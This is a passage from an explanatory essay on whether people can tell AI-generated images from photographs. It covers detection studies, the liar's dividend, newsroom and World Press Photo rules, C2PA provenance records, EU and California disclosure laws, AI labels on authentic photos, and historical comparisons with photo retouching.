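| Pavão's portraits, 2025 | 52% | 44% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Insurance and shopping disputes, 2026 | 65% | 36% | 0.76 | −0.02 |

In the 2025 study, people judged real photographs much more accurately than generated ones, largely because they tended to answer "real". For the news scenes, they labelled 33% of the generated images as AI, but also 24% of the real photographs, so they saw little difference between the two kinds of image.

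The study attributes the poor results on news scenes to the subject matter, but the difference in image generators may be a better explanation. All the AI-generated news scenes came from two fairly recent models, while the everyday scenes came from a mixture that included much older ones, whose faults are easier to see.

Results also vary widely between generators and subjects. In Högemann, Betke and Thomas's *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 104 people spotted 63.7% of generated landscapes, buildings and interiors overall, but only 29% of those from the FLUX.1-dev model. In the online quiz described in Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people got 62% right, doing best with portraits and worst with landscapes. An average for "AI-generated images" therefore depends heavily on which images the researchers chose, and the differences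 between the studies in the table are not a trend.

### Why practice with older fakes may not carry over

People who spotted retouched photographs often noticed that one part didn't match the rest, such as an area with the wrong colour or brightness, or a patch of smoke that appeared twice. Most current AI generators make the whole picture in one process, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a picture matching the user's description remains. The picture therefore has no border between original and added parts, and viewers who learned to look for one can only look for things that a camera would not have recorded.

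Early generators often produced distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and similar flaws, but an expert told CBS News for *Can you spot an AI image?* that these have largely disappeared. If one appears, the forger can often ask the program to correct it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that let users fix one part of a picture through conversation while keeping the rest. Some also accept reference pictures, so that the same person looks alike across a series of invented scenes. Comparing several pictures of an event used to be good advice, but the pictures may now agree because one person generated them all.

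Viewers have responded by looking for different signs. Participants told Högemann and colleagues that images from the newer models looked "too perfect". Judging pictures this way is risky, because professional photographers also try to make pictures look perfect. The sign may also disappear. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) quotes the Microsoft researchers' view that a generator's look comes from the pictures it was trained on. A company could therefore remove the glossy look by training a model on ordinary phone snapshots.

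Sharing a picture also removes evidence of whether it was generated. In the 2025 study, the researchers sent pictures through messaging and social media apps two to six times. The apps compressed them, leaving them in roughly the condition in which most people see news pictures. At first, people identified 46% of the generated news scenes in their original form but only 23% after sharing. They also mistook 21% of the real news photographs shared in the same way for generated ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

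The content of a picture may remain a useful clue that it is AI-generated for longer than its texture. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) describes a study of more than 28,000 AI-generated images on Instagram by the communication researcher Cindy Shen and her co-authors. Even the most photorealistic images had physically implausible features, impossible behaviour or fantastical settings. But the study covered only images already known to be AI-generated, so it can't show whether undetected ones have the same flaws. Someone faking a cracked phone screen for a refund also has no reason to put it in a fantastical setting.

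People can still learn to detect current fakes with training. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained people to recognise generated faces by six characteristics, in some cases with "near-perfect accuracy". The intelligence analysts in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues also improved after a half-hour lesson. Before the lesson, they scored 73%, about the same as the general public, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026).

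Unaided practice helps much less. Users who repeated Pavão's test improved only slightly. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people got 63% of their first five pictures right and 64% of their last five. Both results fit the earlier finding that people get better at spotting retouched photographs when they are told whether each answer was right. People trained on today's generators may also need frequent retraining, because each new model can remove the faults they learned to spot.

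The evidence is less clear on whether viewers would do better by taking more time. Pavão's users averaged 7.3 seconds per picture, and their quick answers were close to random, while their slower ones were more often right. In the experiment on insurance and shopping disputes, the fastest fifth of answers, at about 12 seconds each, were 72% correct, but the slowest fifth, at about two minutes each, were only 61% correct. The results probably differ because the second experiment included some obvious fakes, which people could dismiss quickly, whereas Pavão had removed the obvious ones. Neither study varied how long people were told to look, so neither can show whether extra time helps.

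### Whether doubt is spreading to authentic photographs

The tests in the table give no sign that viewers generally reject more real photographs than they used to, as they would if doubt were spreading. Viewers rejected between 21% and 49% of the real photographs in these tests. In the 2017 tests with retouched pictures, they rejected 28% of one set of originals and 42% of the other. The pictures and the people differed too much between the earlier and later tests to rule out a general rise.

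Conjointly's series is the only one of these with an earlier round for comparison. Between June 2023 and October 2024, the share of real photographs that consumers correctly identified fell, and the share of AI-generated images they correctly identified fell more steeply. They therefore called fewer pictures AI overall, the opposite of what growing suspicion would produce. Either they had become worse at telling the two kinds apart, or the firm had given them a harder set.

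People's descriptions of their own habits sound more alarming. Most people in the 2025 study said that they lean towards "AI-generated" when they can't decide, which the study calls a crisis of trust. Yet the same people's answers leaned clearly towards "real", especially among those who judged news scenes. They may have been undecided about only a few pictures and assumed the rest were photographs without much thought. Or they may have described how cautious they would like to be.

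The study also tested people again after showing them a few extra examples of real and generated pictures. They then rejected fewer real photographs, which suggests that seeing fakes had not made them doubt everything. For news scenes, the share of real photographs they called AI fell from 24% to 17%, and the share of generated images they caught rose from 33% to 46%. For everyday scenes, the share of real photographs they called AI fell from 21% to 19%, and the share of generated images they caught rose from 51% to 65%.

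This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because everyone saw the examples before taking the second test, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The second round apparently repeated the pictures from the first, since the study used only 240 test pictures, 120 for each group. It also tested examples chosen for teaching, whereas most people learn about AI fakes from news reports and other users' accusations. In Nightingale's 2022 study, the short video about retouching was closer to a warning, and it made older viewers reject more genuine photographs without clearly improving their judgement.

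Whether people doubt a real photograph depends partly on what it shows. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people rejected 51% of the real receipts but only 31% of the real pictures of damaged electronics. They missed fewer fake receipts (29%) than fake pictures of electronics (43%), so they were more suspicious of receipts, real or fake. Perhaps they remembered that older generators garbled text and distrusted any crumpled or badly printed receipt. PetaPixel reports that some of the hardest pictures to judge in Microsoft's quiz were real photographs with unusual lighting.

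The overall rejection rate in the disputes experiment slightly understates people's doubts because it leaves out "unsure" answers. There were 146 of these, 94 of them about real photographs. If these also count as doubts, viewers failed to accept 40% of the real photographs. An honest customer whose parcel arrived broken would have reason to worry about that. Shops would have reason to worry too, since the paper also cites reports that customers claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods and that platforms couldn't identify the fakes.

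In all these experiments, researchers asked people to look for fakes. In a study published on 21 August 2026, the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, instead showed people web pages with either a stock photograph or an AI-generated image at the top and asked whether they trusted the company. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), itself an AI-generated article, viewers who suspected AI trusted the company less, even when the picture was real. Otherwise, the kind of picture made no difference to trust. One participant said of a photograph of real people, "the image seems again like its fake/AI generated".

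The study shows that people sometimes suspect a picture is fake without being prompted, and that they can suspect the wrong one. It is weaker evidence that suspicion causes the loss of trust, because the study did not assign people to be suspicious. Someone who already distrusted a company might have been quicker to call its photograph fake. Oliver's online workers had similarly let their opinion of the subject affect their ratings of the picture.

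Better information about how pictures were made might help people suspect the right ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype social media feed in which people who post AI-generated or AI-edited pictures mark the generated areas and explain why they used AI. Viewers can check these statements against an automatic detector, see the person's record of disclosure and blur the generated parts. Fifteen viewers used it to assess nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

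Participants used the disclosures and said the feed made them more aware of pictures that were only partly AI-edited. But when they approved of someone's disclosure, they didn't consistently trust what the picture showed. That seems reasonable, since a person can be honest about a picture's origin and still be wrong about the war. The experiment was too small to give reliable percentages, and it didn't measure whether credits for AI-made pictures changed belief in authentic ones. In earlier interviews for the project, one of four viewers said they increasingly assumed that content was synthetic.

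LeeYouk also suggests that spectacular generated pictures of wars and disasters may raise people's expectations of what destruction looks like, so that real photographs seem unimpressive. Viewers could then take a real disaster less seriously without doubting that the photograph was genuine, and detection tests would miss this effect. The paper doesn't test this idea.

Constant doubt takes effort, even when it is accurate. Shen told Russell that "seeing is believing" used to save people from having to question everything they saw. She said making scepticism the default is inefficient because "it puts the burden on individuals to constantly question what they see". She compares AI-generated junk and misinformation to pollution, which individuals can't fix by being careful. In 2019, she and her colleagues had called scepticism about pictures a good start.

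This is an argument rather than a measurement, but rough numbers can illustrate it. Someone who sees 200 pictures a day and studies each for 15 seconds would spend 50 minutes a day on it, and Pavão's results suggest that they would still be wrong about many of the difficult ones. Most people will sensibly not do this. They are more likely to doubt only pictures that surprise or annoy them, which could produce the selective suspicion that Gawronski and colleagues distinguish from a general tendency to judge things fake.

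### The Alex Pretti video and the liar's dividend

In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. Early that year people dismissed an authentic video of him as AI-generated. Anyone who did not want to accept what the video showed could now plausibly reject it without pointing to a mistake in it or explaining who had made it.

When Libya's ambassador called the American fighter photographs fake in 1989, he was accusing the Pentagon of an elaborate forgery. By 2026, people knew that a stranger with a phone could make a convincing fake, so they could call the Pretti video fake without alleging a conspiracy. But the case doesn't show how many people believed the video was fake, or whether those who did would otherwise have accepted it as real. Some may have already made up their minds about Pretti and used AI as a convenient excuse to reject the video.

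In *The Liar's Dividend*, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some also saw an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. These false denials won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when people had watched it on video.

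The experiments suggest that a liar's dividend exists but that, at the time, video largely protected against it. They took place before convincing AI-generated video was widely available, so that protection may have weakened since. The experiments didn't test photographs, which might fall somewhere between written reports and video. The denials also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. A politician could therefore benefit from calling real evidence fake without making the public trust the media less, and a survey of general trust would not detect the benefit.

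Detection software can appear to support a false claim that a real picture is AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a test of five leading tools by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Overall, the tools called authentic images AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and the worst did so 40% of the time. Someone who wanted to discredit a real picture could try all five and publish only a result that called it AI-generated. If the tools made their mistakes independently and NewsGuard gave each the same number of pictures, at least one would mislabel an authentic picture this way about 55% of the time.

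General-purpose AI models give equally inconsistent answers. The four that Tan and colleagues tested never called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they caught only 6% of the images from Google's strongest generator. Someone defending a fake could therefore cite one of these models, while someone attacking a real portrait could cite Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled most real portraits as AI-generated in a different study. People in the disputes experiment made both kinds of error, but they were right more often when they felt more confident.

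### What surveys have found since 2024

Surveys might show a slow change in belief that one-off experiments miss. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 37% of Americans think it is easy to know whether information is true. That share has changed little since 2024, although image generators have improved a great deal since then. The question covered all kinds of information, so respondents could have been thinking of politicians or medical advice. But if AI-generated images had quickly convinced people that they could no longer tell what was true, the share should have dropped.

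People may even have become more confident that they can tell AI-generated images from real ones. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that 42% of 301 US adults felt confident of this in September 2025, up from 31% in June 2023. Their accuracy remained low. Perhaps people who had used image generators thought this had taught them what to look for.

Other surveys give very different figures for confidence, mainly because they count different answers. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% were confident in the summer of 2025, made up of 41% who were "somewhat confident" and 16% who were "very confident". A Pew survey of about 5,000 US adults found only 12% confident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*. If Pew counted only the strongest answers, as it did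 in reporting that 76% think it extremely or very important to know what AI has made, the two surveys roughly agree. Comparing the 57% directly with the 12% could wrongly suggest that confidence had collapsed.

Many young adults also overestimate their ability to spot AI images. The spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll showed people two pairs of headshots, one pair real and one pair AI-generated (The Nation, 2026). Most respondents aged 18 to 34 had said they could detect AI-generated content, but the magazine reports that 80% of them could identify the AI images only half the time. Four headshots are too few to measure any one person's skill, but the group as a whole did badly given how confident most of them were.

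In the disputes experiment, people were right 65% of the time, but their average confidence corresponded to being right 85% of the time on the paper's scale. People who think they can judge a picture by eye have little reason to look for its source.

The measurements so far show neither recalibration nor a broad rise in general suspicion. Researchers can't show recalibration without knowing what share of the pictures people see are accurate, and nobody has a reliable figure. No known survey has repeatedly measured belief in photographs since image generators became popular. Viewers in the experiments showed little general suspicion. They either leaned towards answering "real" or hardly leaned at all, even though they all knew to look for fakes and half the pictures in most of the tests were fake.

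The best-supported change is that people have become worse at spotting generated images because the images have improved. If viewers had otherwise stayed the same, they would now accept more fakes and reject about as many real photographs as before, and most of the results fit that pattern. The dismissal of the Pretti video and the distrust of real photographs in the Nielsen Norman Group's study show that people sometimes doubt authentic pictures because they know about AI, but neither shows how often this happens or whether it happened less in 2023.

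## Disclosure rules for AI-generated images

Viewers do little better than chance at telling the newest AI-generated images from photographs, so they depend heavily on being told where a picture came from. Since Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion made image generators widely available in 2022, newsrooms have mostly tried to keep AI-generated images out of their news coverage, while governments have mostly required labels.

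### Newsroom rules since 2022

The Associated Press published its rules on AI in August 2023, about a year after AI image generators came out. Bauder (2023), an AP reporter, wrote that the agency was one of "a handful" of news organisations that had begun to write such rules.

Barrett writes in *Standards around generative AI* that the AP does not alter any elements of its photographs, so staff may not use generative AI to add or remove any. This applies the ban from the AP's 1990 memorandum to a new tool, which probably explains why a year was enough. The AP also refuses to send out generated images that it suspects are false depictions of reality. If an AI-generated illustration or artwork is itself the news, for instance because it has won a prize, the AP can use it with a clear label in the caption.

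*How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* reports that some of the agency's customers had demanded "nothing that AI has touched". It adds that the AP ruled out generated imagery from the start and updates its AI guidelines every six months. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists uses from the July 2026 version, such as translation, transcription and headlines, all of which involve research or text. Reuters's handbook has long banned adding to or deleting from the original image, which covers generative fill without naming it.

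The New York Times has different rules for staff and freelancers. Its newsroom must label any AI-generated images or video it publishes, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. Freelancers may not submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, as Harrison Dupré reports from an e-mail the paper sent them in 2026. Taken literally, that forbids even sharpening a picture with such a tool. The Guardian amended its editorial code in March 2026 to require openness with readers and a senior editor's approval for significant uses of AI (Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI*).

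In November 2023, World Press Photo planned to accept AI-generated images in its contest's Open Format category, but after several days of complaints it banned them there too. Domus' *World's top photojournalism prize says no to AI-improved pictures* (2023) reports that photographers may use AI tools that make automatic adjustments, but not tools that introduce new information. The banned tools include Photoshop's generative fill, which adds new content, and some programs that raise a picture's resolution by inventing plausible detail. According to AI Directory, the contest still disqualified entries for using generative fill in 2026 and also limited some smartphone features.

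"New information" is a better test than asking what photographers used to do in a darkroom, because people can apply it without knowing how darkrooms worked. But it is less precise than it sounds, because ordinary digital cameras already calculate most of a picture's colour values, as Campbell pointed out, and phones go much further.

Guidance for newsrooms without their own standards department came later. The Poynter Institute published its first AI guidelines in March 2024 and added material on pictures in June 2025. Poynter (2025) lets each newsroom decide whether to ban AI-made images or allow them with disclosure. In 2026, the Society of Professional Journalists drafted the first revision in 12 years of its voluntary ethics code, which hangs in many American newsrooms. AI was the main reason for the revision (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*).

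### The Princess of Wales's family photograph

The news agencies' most famous decision about an altered photograph in these years concerned a picture of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children, and had nothing to do with AI. Kensington Palace released the picture on 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain. Catherine had been out of public view since an operation in January, and the palace wanted to reassure people about her health.

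The agencies looked more closely at the picture after sending it to their clients and saw that part of Princess Charlotte's left sleeve didn't line up with the rest. By that night the AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images had issued kill notices, which tell clients to withdraw a picture. The next day Catherine apologised on X, writing that she did "occasionally experiment with editing".

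The AP said that the source appeared to have manipulated the image in a way that didn't meet the agency's photo standards. Those standards allow cropping and modest changes of tone, but the broken sleeve suggested that somebody had moved or replaced part of the picture. The edits were probably meant to tidy up a family portrait, but the AP's rule applied regardless of their purpose or whether they misled anyone. Under the looser wording that the National Press Photographers Association adopted in 1990, which bans changes that deceive the public, the palace could at least have argued that nobody had been misled about anything important.

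The agencies acted in less than a day, but they had already distributed the picture when they noticed the fault. They noticed it because the editing was careless, much as a newspaper employee had caught Brian Walski in 2003, and they might well have missed a neater edit.

The Conversation (2024) finds the episode fairly reassuring, for reasons close to Habgood-Coote's. It points out that people outside journalism have no strong norm against editing family pictures, and that phones now combine several shots automatically. The palace's mistake was to fall short of the standards for a public organisation, and the press was able to hold it to them. The press can do this for pictures that pass through an agency, but the palace had also posted the photograph on its own social media accounts, where a kill notice has no force.

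The withdrawal set off more speculation about Catherine's health. Phil Chetwynd, global news director of Agence France-Presse, told the BBC that his agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. Getty then added a note to a photograph of the late Queen Elizabeth II with her grandchildren and great-grandchildren, stating that it had been digitally enhanced before the palace released it in 2023. On 22 March Catherine announced in a video that she had cancer, and some people online insisted that the video was AI-generated.

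Rumours about her had been spreading for weeks before the palace released the edited photograph, so the photograph may not explain that last reaction. Its effect on picture editors is much clearer. They had believed the photograph because of where it came from, and they stopped trusting that one source. It is unknown whether the public also became slower to believe royal photographs, because there is no known survey from before and after.

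### How a provenance record works

A provenance record could have shown the agencies straight away that the palace picture had been through an editing program. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and its records are publicly called Content Credentials.

A camera that supports the standard attaches details to each picture, such as the camera model, the time and sometimes the place. It also uses a formula to turn the image data into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The camera then signs the details and the hash with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

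If the photographer edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, with recording switched on, the program lists the edits, calculates a new hash for the edited picture and signs the result with its own key. The new record includes the camera's, so the history grows with each step.

A viewer's software can then check whether the signature is valid, whether it comes from a signer the software recognises, and whether the hash still matches the picture. If all three checks pass, nobody has changed the file since the last signature, and the viewer can see who signed it and what they declared.

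None of this proves that the declarations are true or that the picture shows what its caption claims. AI Frontiers describes how someone can use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Skilled attackers can also create records that contain false statements. Staging a scene is even easier, since a signed photograph of an actor playing dead is a valid record.

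Signed records of when and where a photograph was taken can still expose some older forms of deception. Such a record would have shown that the New York American's 1913 caption about murdered children was false, but only to readers who checked the record.

A signature identifies someone who vouches for the picture, much as witnesses did in American courts from the 1880s, but a camera can't be cross-examined as a witness can.

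### What a missing record shows

Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the record, and social media platforms often discard the record when they process an upload. Even if a platform keeps it, compressing the picture changes the image data, so the hash in the record no longer matches unless the platform adds its own entry and signs again. A picture that has lost its record looks the same as before, and viewers can't tell whether it ever had one.

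Researchers led by Rijsbosch audited AI labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, according to LeeYouk's summary. They uploaded AI-generated material that carried standard provenance signals. The platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly stripped the signals. Among deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk subject areas, the platforms had labelled only 33%.

A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and that the platform labels 33% of those and none of the real photographs. Of the 934 unlabelled pictures, 134 are AI-generated, so seeing no label should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 20% to about 14%. If the platform labelled 61% of the AI-generated pictures, the estimate would fall to about 9%.

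A missing digital signature from a camera is poor evidence that a picture is fake. In 2023 Leica began selling a camera that signs its photographs, and other manufacturers have followed, but most existing photographs come from devices that never signed anything. Someone who rejected every unsigned picture would reject nearly all photographs, including all those from Abu Ghraib.

There are two partial remedies for the stripping of provenance data from images. A company can hide a watermark in the pixels, as Google does with SynthID, so that a trace survives when the attached data is gone, though manipulating the picture can weaken the watermark. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of the picture in a database, which lets software match a stripped copy to its original record. Starting in 2027, California will forbid large platforms from stripping standard provenance data, according to AI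 Frontiers.

Adoption of C2PA data grew quickly in 2026, mostly in software that makes and edits pictures. Adobe added the data to its applications during August, according to its *Generative AI content transparency* (2026), and they now attach it automatically to work that involves generative AI. Platforms use this information differently. LinkedIn displays the Content Credentials it finds, Meta explains whether a label comes from technical signals or from the person who posted, and TikTok only identifies the content as AI-generated.

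### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Adobe acted because new laws required it to. The most far-reaching is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Article 50 divides disclosure duties between companies that provide generators and organisations that use them. Providers must mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover AI that only assists with standard editing or that leaves the original substantially unchanged.

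The EU's AI Act requires organisations that publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, no later than when people first see it. The act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, a more discreet notice is enough.

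The law's disclosure rules for newspapers are stricter for images than for text. A publisher need not disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception does not cover deepfake images.

Article 50's duty to disclose doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. If a private individual made the fake picture of a damaged bridge that stopped trains in Lancaster in 2025, that person would not have had to disclose it even in an EU country. The generator's provider would have had to put a machine-readable mark in the file, but a screenshot can remove such a mark.

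Article 50's disclosure duty for deepfakes and its marking duty for new generators took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market got a few more months to add the marks. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so Article 50 at least avoids the main weakness of Israel's law on retouched models, which had no penalty.

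California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to HaystackID. These companies must embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered something. China has required hidden labels in file data since September 2025. It also requires platforms to check for those labels and show a notice, and bans removing them maliciously.

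### AI labels on authentic photographs

In November 2026, these laws caused trouble for The New York Times, even though it bans the fakes they were aimed at. In an e-mail described in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026), Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in her department, told the newspaper's contributing photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. They warned that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can cause the file to include data identifying the photograph as AI-generated.

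*AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) explains how that could happen. Adobe's programs have two layers of provenance data. Photographers can switch the editing history on or off, but they can't switch off the legally required label for generative AI. A Lightroom user complained to Adobe that edited photographs still carried the AI label although Content Credentials were off, and a moderator replied that this was by design.

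Adobe says that only generative tools trigger the label. But photographers can't always tell which tools are generative, and the technology site The Verge reported that older options such as automated selection may now count as AI. Going back to Photoshop 2026 may not prevent labeling, because its generative tools may also add labels.

AI labels depend on which tool was used, while newsroom rules depend mainly on how the picture was changed. A photo gets an AI label if the photographer uses a generative tool to remove a speck of dust, even though the AP's 1990 memorandum allowed removing dust in principle. It gets no label if the photographer darkens the background by hand until the people in it vanish, which the Charlotte Observer banned in 2003. Adobe's label can record whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it, but a platform may show the same notice for both.

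The Times's instruction is blunt, but it makes sense as a temporary measure. The paper cannot list the risky features without knowing what they are, and Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions by 24 November.

### What labels do to belief

If The Verge is right that the Times wants to keep AI labels off its photographs, the newspaper presumably expects readers to distrust a labelled picture even when it is accurate. Several experiments that LeeYouk reviews suggest this expectation is reasonable.

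The most relevant study, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, tested claims illustrated with pictures. Labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims that came with them, as intended. But people also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement about whether the claim was true, though it described only the picture's origin.

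Some of the scepticism about true claims may have been sensible. A newspaper reporting a real flood can usually get a photograph of it, so a generated illustration is a mild reason for doubt. The extra belief in false claims is harder to defend, because a real photograph with a false caption is one of the oldest and easiest ways to mislead people.

Unlabelled AI fakes probably benefit in the same way. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the effect with human-made pictures, but viewers can't tell a photograph that never needed a label from a generated image that has lost one. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, the other two-thirds may become more convincing than if none were labelled. In an earlier experiment by Shen, Kasra and O'Brien, some people found an altered picture more credible once a dial wrongly marked it "Un-altered". This is consistent with the effect, though a missing label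 is a much weaker assurance than an explicit one.

Labels may also lead readers to overestimate how much AI was used. Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, largely because they assumed that AI had produced the whole thing without human involvement. The study tested headlines rather than photographs, but a reader who made the same assumption about a news photograph with one generative edit would conclude that the scene never happened.

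A more informative label sometimes helps. In a study by Li and Lu, people responded better to generated news images when the publisher explained that it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost or gave no reason, but they still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. In another experiment, people said they preferred detailed notices about AI use and human oversight in news. The detail prompted more of them to check sources, but it also reduced their trust and their subscriptions.

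Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how a picture was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Warnings may be more useful for platforms trying to reduce deception, but someone has to judge each picture first, whereas software can attach an AI label automatically.

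Publishers who disclose AI use can lose trust. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had used generative fill to make pictures fit a magazine's layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor, as National Geographic's editor had when staff moved the pyramids in a photograph to fit a page. The creator also feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past.

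## Whether the earlier timelines apply to AI-generated media

China required labels on AI-generated images about three years after the public got access to image generators. No known law required anyone to disclose digital retouching until about 30 years after magazines took it up. The shorter gap may not mean that society is adjusting to fakes faster, because these dates record only what governments did, and AI-generated images may differ too much from retouched ones for the comparison to hold.

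### The adjustment intervals compared

In the table, the numbers in brackets are years since the technique became available. A minus sign means that the response came first.

| | Studio retouching and composites | Altered photographs in newspapers | Publishers' retouching computers | Photoshop | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique available | 1850s | early 1890s | 1982 | 1990 | 2022 |
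| First alarm | 1869 (about 15) | unknown | by 1985 (3) | by 1985 (−5) | by 2018 (−4) |
| First written rule | unknown | unknown | 1990 (8) | 1990 (0) | 2023 (1) |
| First prominent enforcement | 1869 (about 15) | about 1905 (10–15) | 2003 (21) | 2003 (13) | by 2026 (4) |
| First legal duty to disclose | unknown | unknown | 2013 (31) | 2013 (23) | 2025 (3) |
| Measured audience change | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

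The alarms are the New York World's column after the Mumler hearing, the Whole Earth Review cover and a run of articles about faked video that Habgood-Coote dates to 2018. Both written rules come from the Associated Press. The enforcement dates are for Mumler's failed prosecution, ridicule in the trade journals, the firing of Brian Walski and World Press Photo's disqualification of entries that used generative fill. The legal duties are Israel's law on digitally slimmed models and China's labelling rules.

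Alarm about a technique came before the written rule on it wherever both dates are known. For Photoshop and AI-generated images, the alarm came before the technique itself, because writers had already seen a costlier or cruder version. The Associated Press, which already forbade fakes, wrote its rules quickly for both, but prominent enforcement took longer.

Publishers' computers and Photoshop have the same response dates, so they are one episode with two starting points. That leaves too few episodes to establish a trend. The table also gives the date of the first response, which may be much earlier than the typical one. In 2013, 23 years after the Associated Press wrote its rule, most of the professionals in Wilson's survey still didn't report having a rule.

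The most striking change is that the time taken to impose a legal duty fell from 31 years to 3, but the laws had different purposes. Israel's parliament was worried about eating disorders, while the AI laws are mainly about deception. Legislators may have acted quickly on AI because they feared it more, so their speed doesn't show that viewers have adjusted any faster.

The bottom row is empty, so the table doesn't directly show whether the earlier timelines apply. That depends on why people kept believing photographs after Photoshop and whether those reasons still hold.

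### Why photographs stayed credible

The philosopher Dominic Lopes credits the professions that use photographs as evidence, because they punish manipulation. In a 2016 passage that Habgood-Coote quotes, he observes that newsrooms and forensic laboratories had largely replaced film with digital files, which are easy to manipulate. The firings of Walski and Patrick Schneider fit this explanation, although editors could punish only the photographers they caught.

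Habgood-Coote builds a more general theory on this, using the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Similarly, someone who believes a photograph relies on the people who make cameras and film as well as on photographers and editors. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers and printers set their colours by reference pictures of pale-skinned women, so photographs misrepresented darker skin even when nobody had retouched them.

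If trust in photographs has always depended on trust in people, then fakes weaken that existing trust rather than forcing viewers to replace the evidence of their eyes with something new. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) gives a short version of this argument and offers American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s as the best historical test. If widespread faking destroyed general belief in photographs, readers of those papers should have become sceptical of news photographs. But nobody measured whether they did, and few of them saw many news photographs.

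Professional norms also can't explain why people believe amateurs. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, point out that phone pictures taken by bystanders, whom no editor could have fired, were essential to reporting on the Arab Spring and the Japanese tsunami of 2011. They compare photographs to animal signals, such as a coral snake's bright stripes, which warn predators that it is venomous. Signals stay reliable when sender and receiver both benefit from honesty, when the sender's body makes lying difficult, when lying is more burdensome than honesty, or when others punish liars. Photography has had some of each. People selling a sofa or sending pictures to relatives usually want to show what is there. A camera also records a scene automatically, while faking a photograph used to take extra work.

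Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that people can usually trust what others tell them partly because liars fear exposure, and recordings make exposure more likely. Sometimes a recording settles a dispute outright, as when a tape showed that President Nixon had known about the Watergate cover-up. More often, she thinks, people speak more carefully because somebody might be recording. She argues that convincing fakes would end both effects, because viewers would have to rely on whoever supplied the recording.

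She raises an objection to her own argument, which is that people have known for decades that photographs can be misleading, yet no such collapse followed. One of her examples fits Habgood-Coote's argument, because it shows someone treating a photograph as testimony and judging the witness. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched for photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians found no signs of faking but refused to certify the pictures. Conan Doyle then relied on the "frank nature" of one of the girls, who had posed with cardboard cut-outs.

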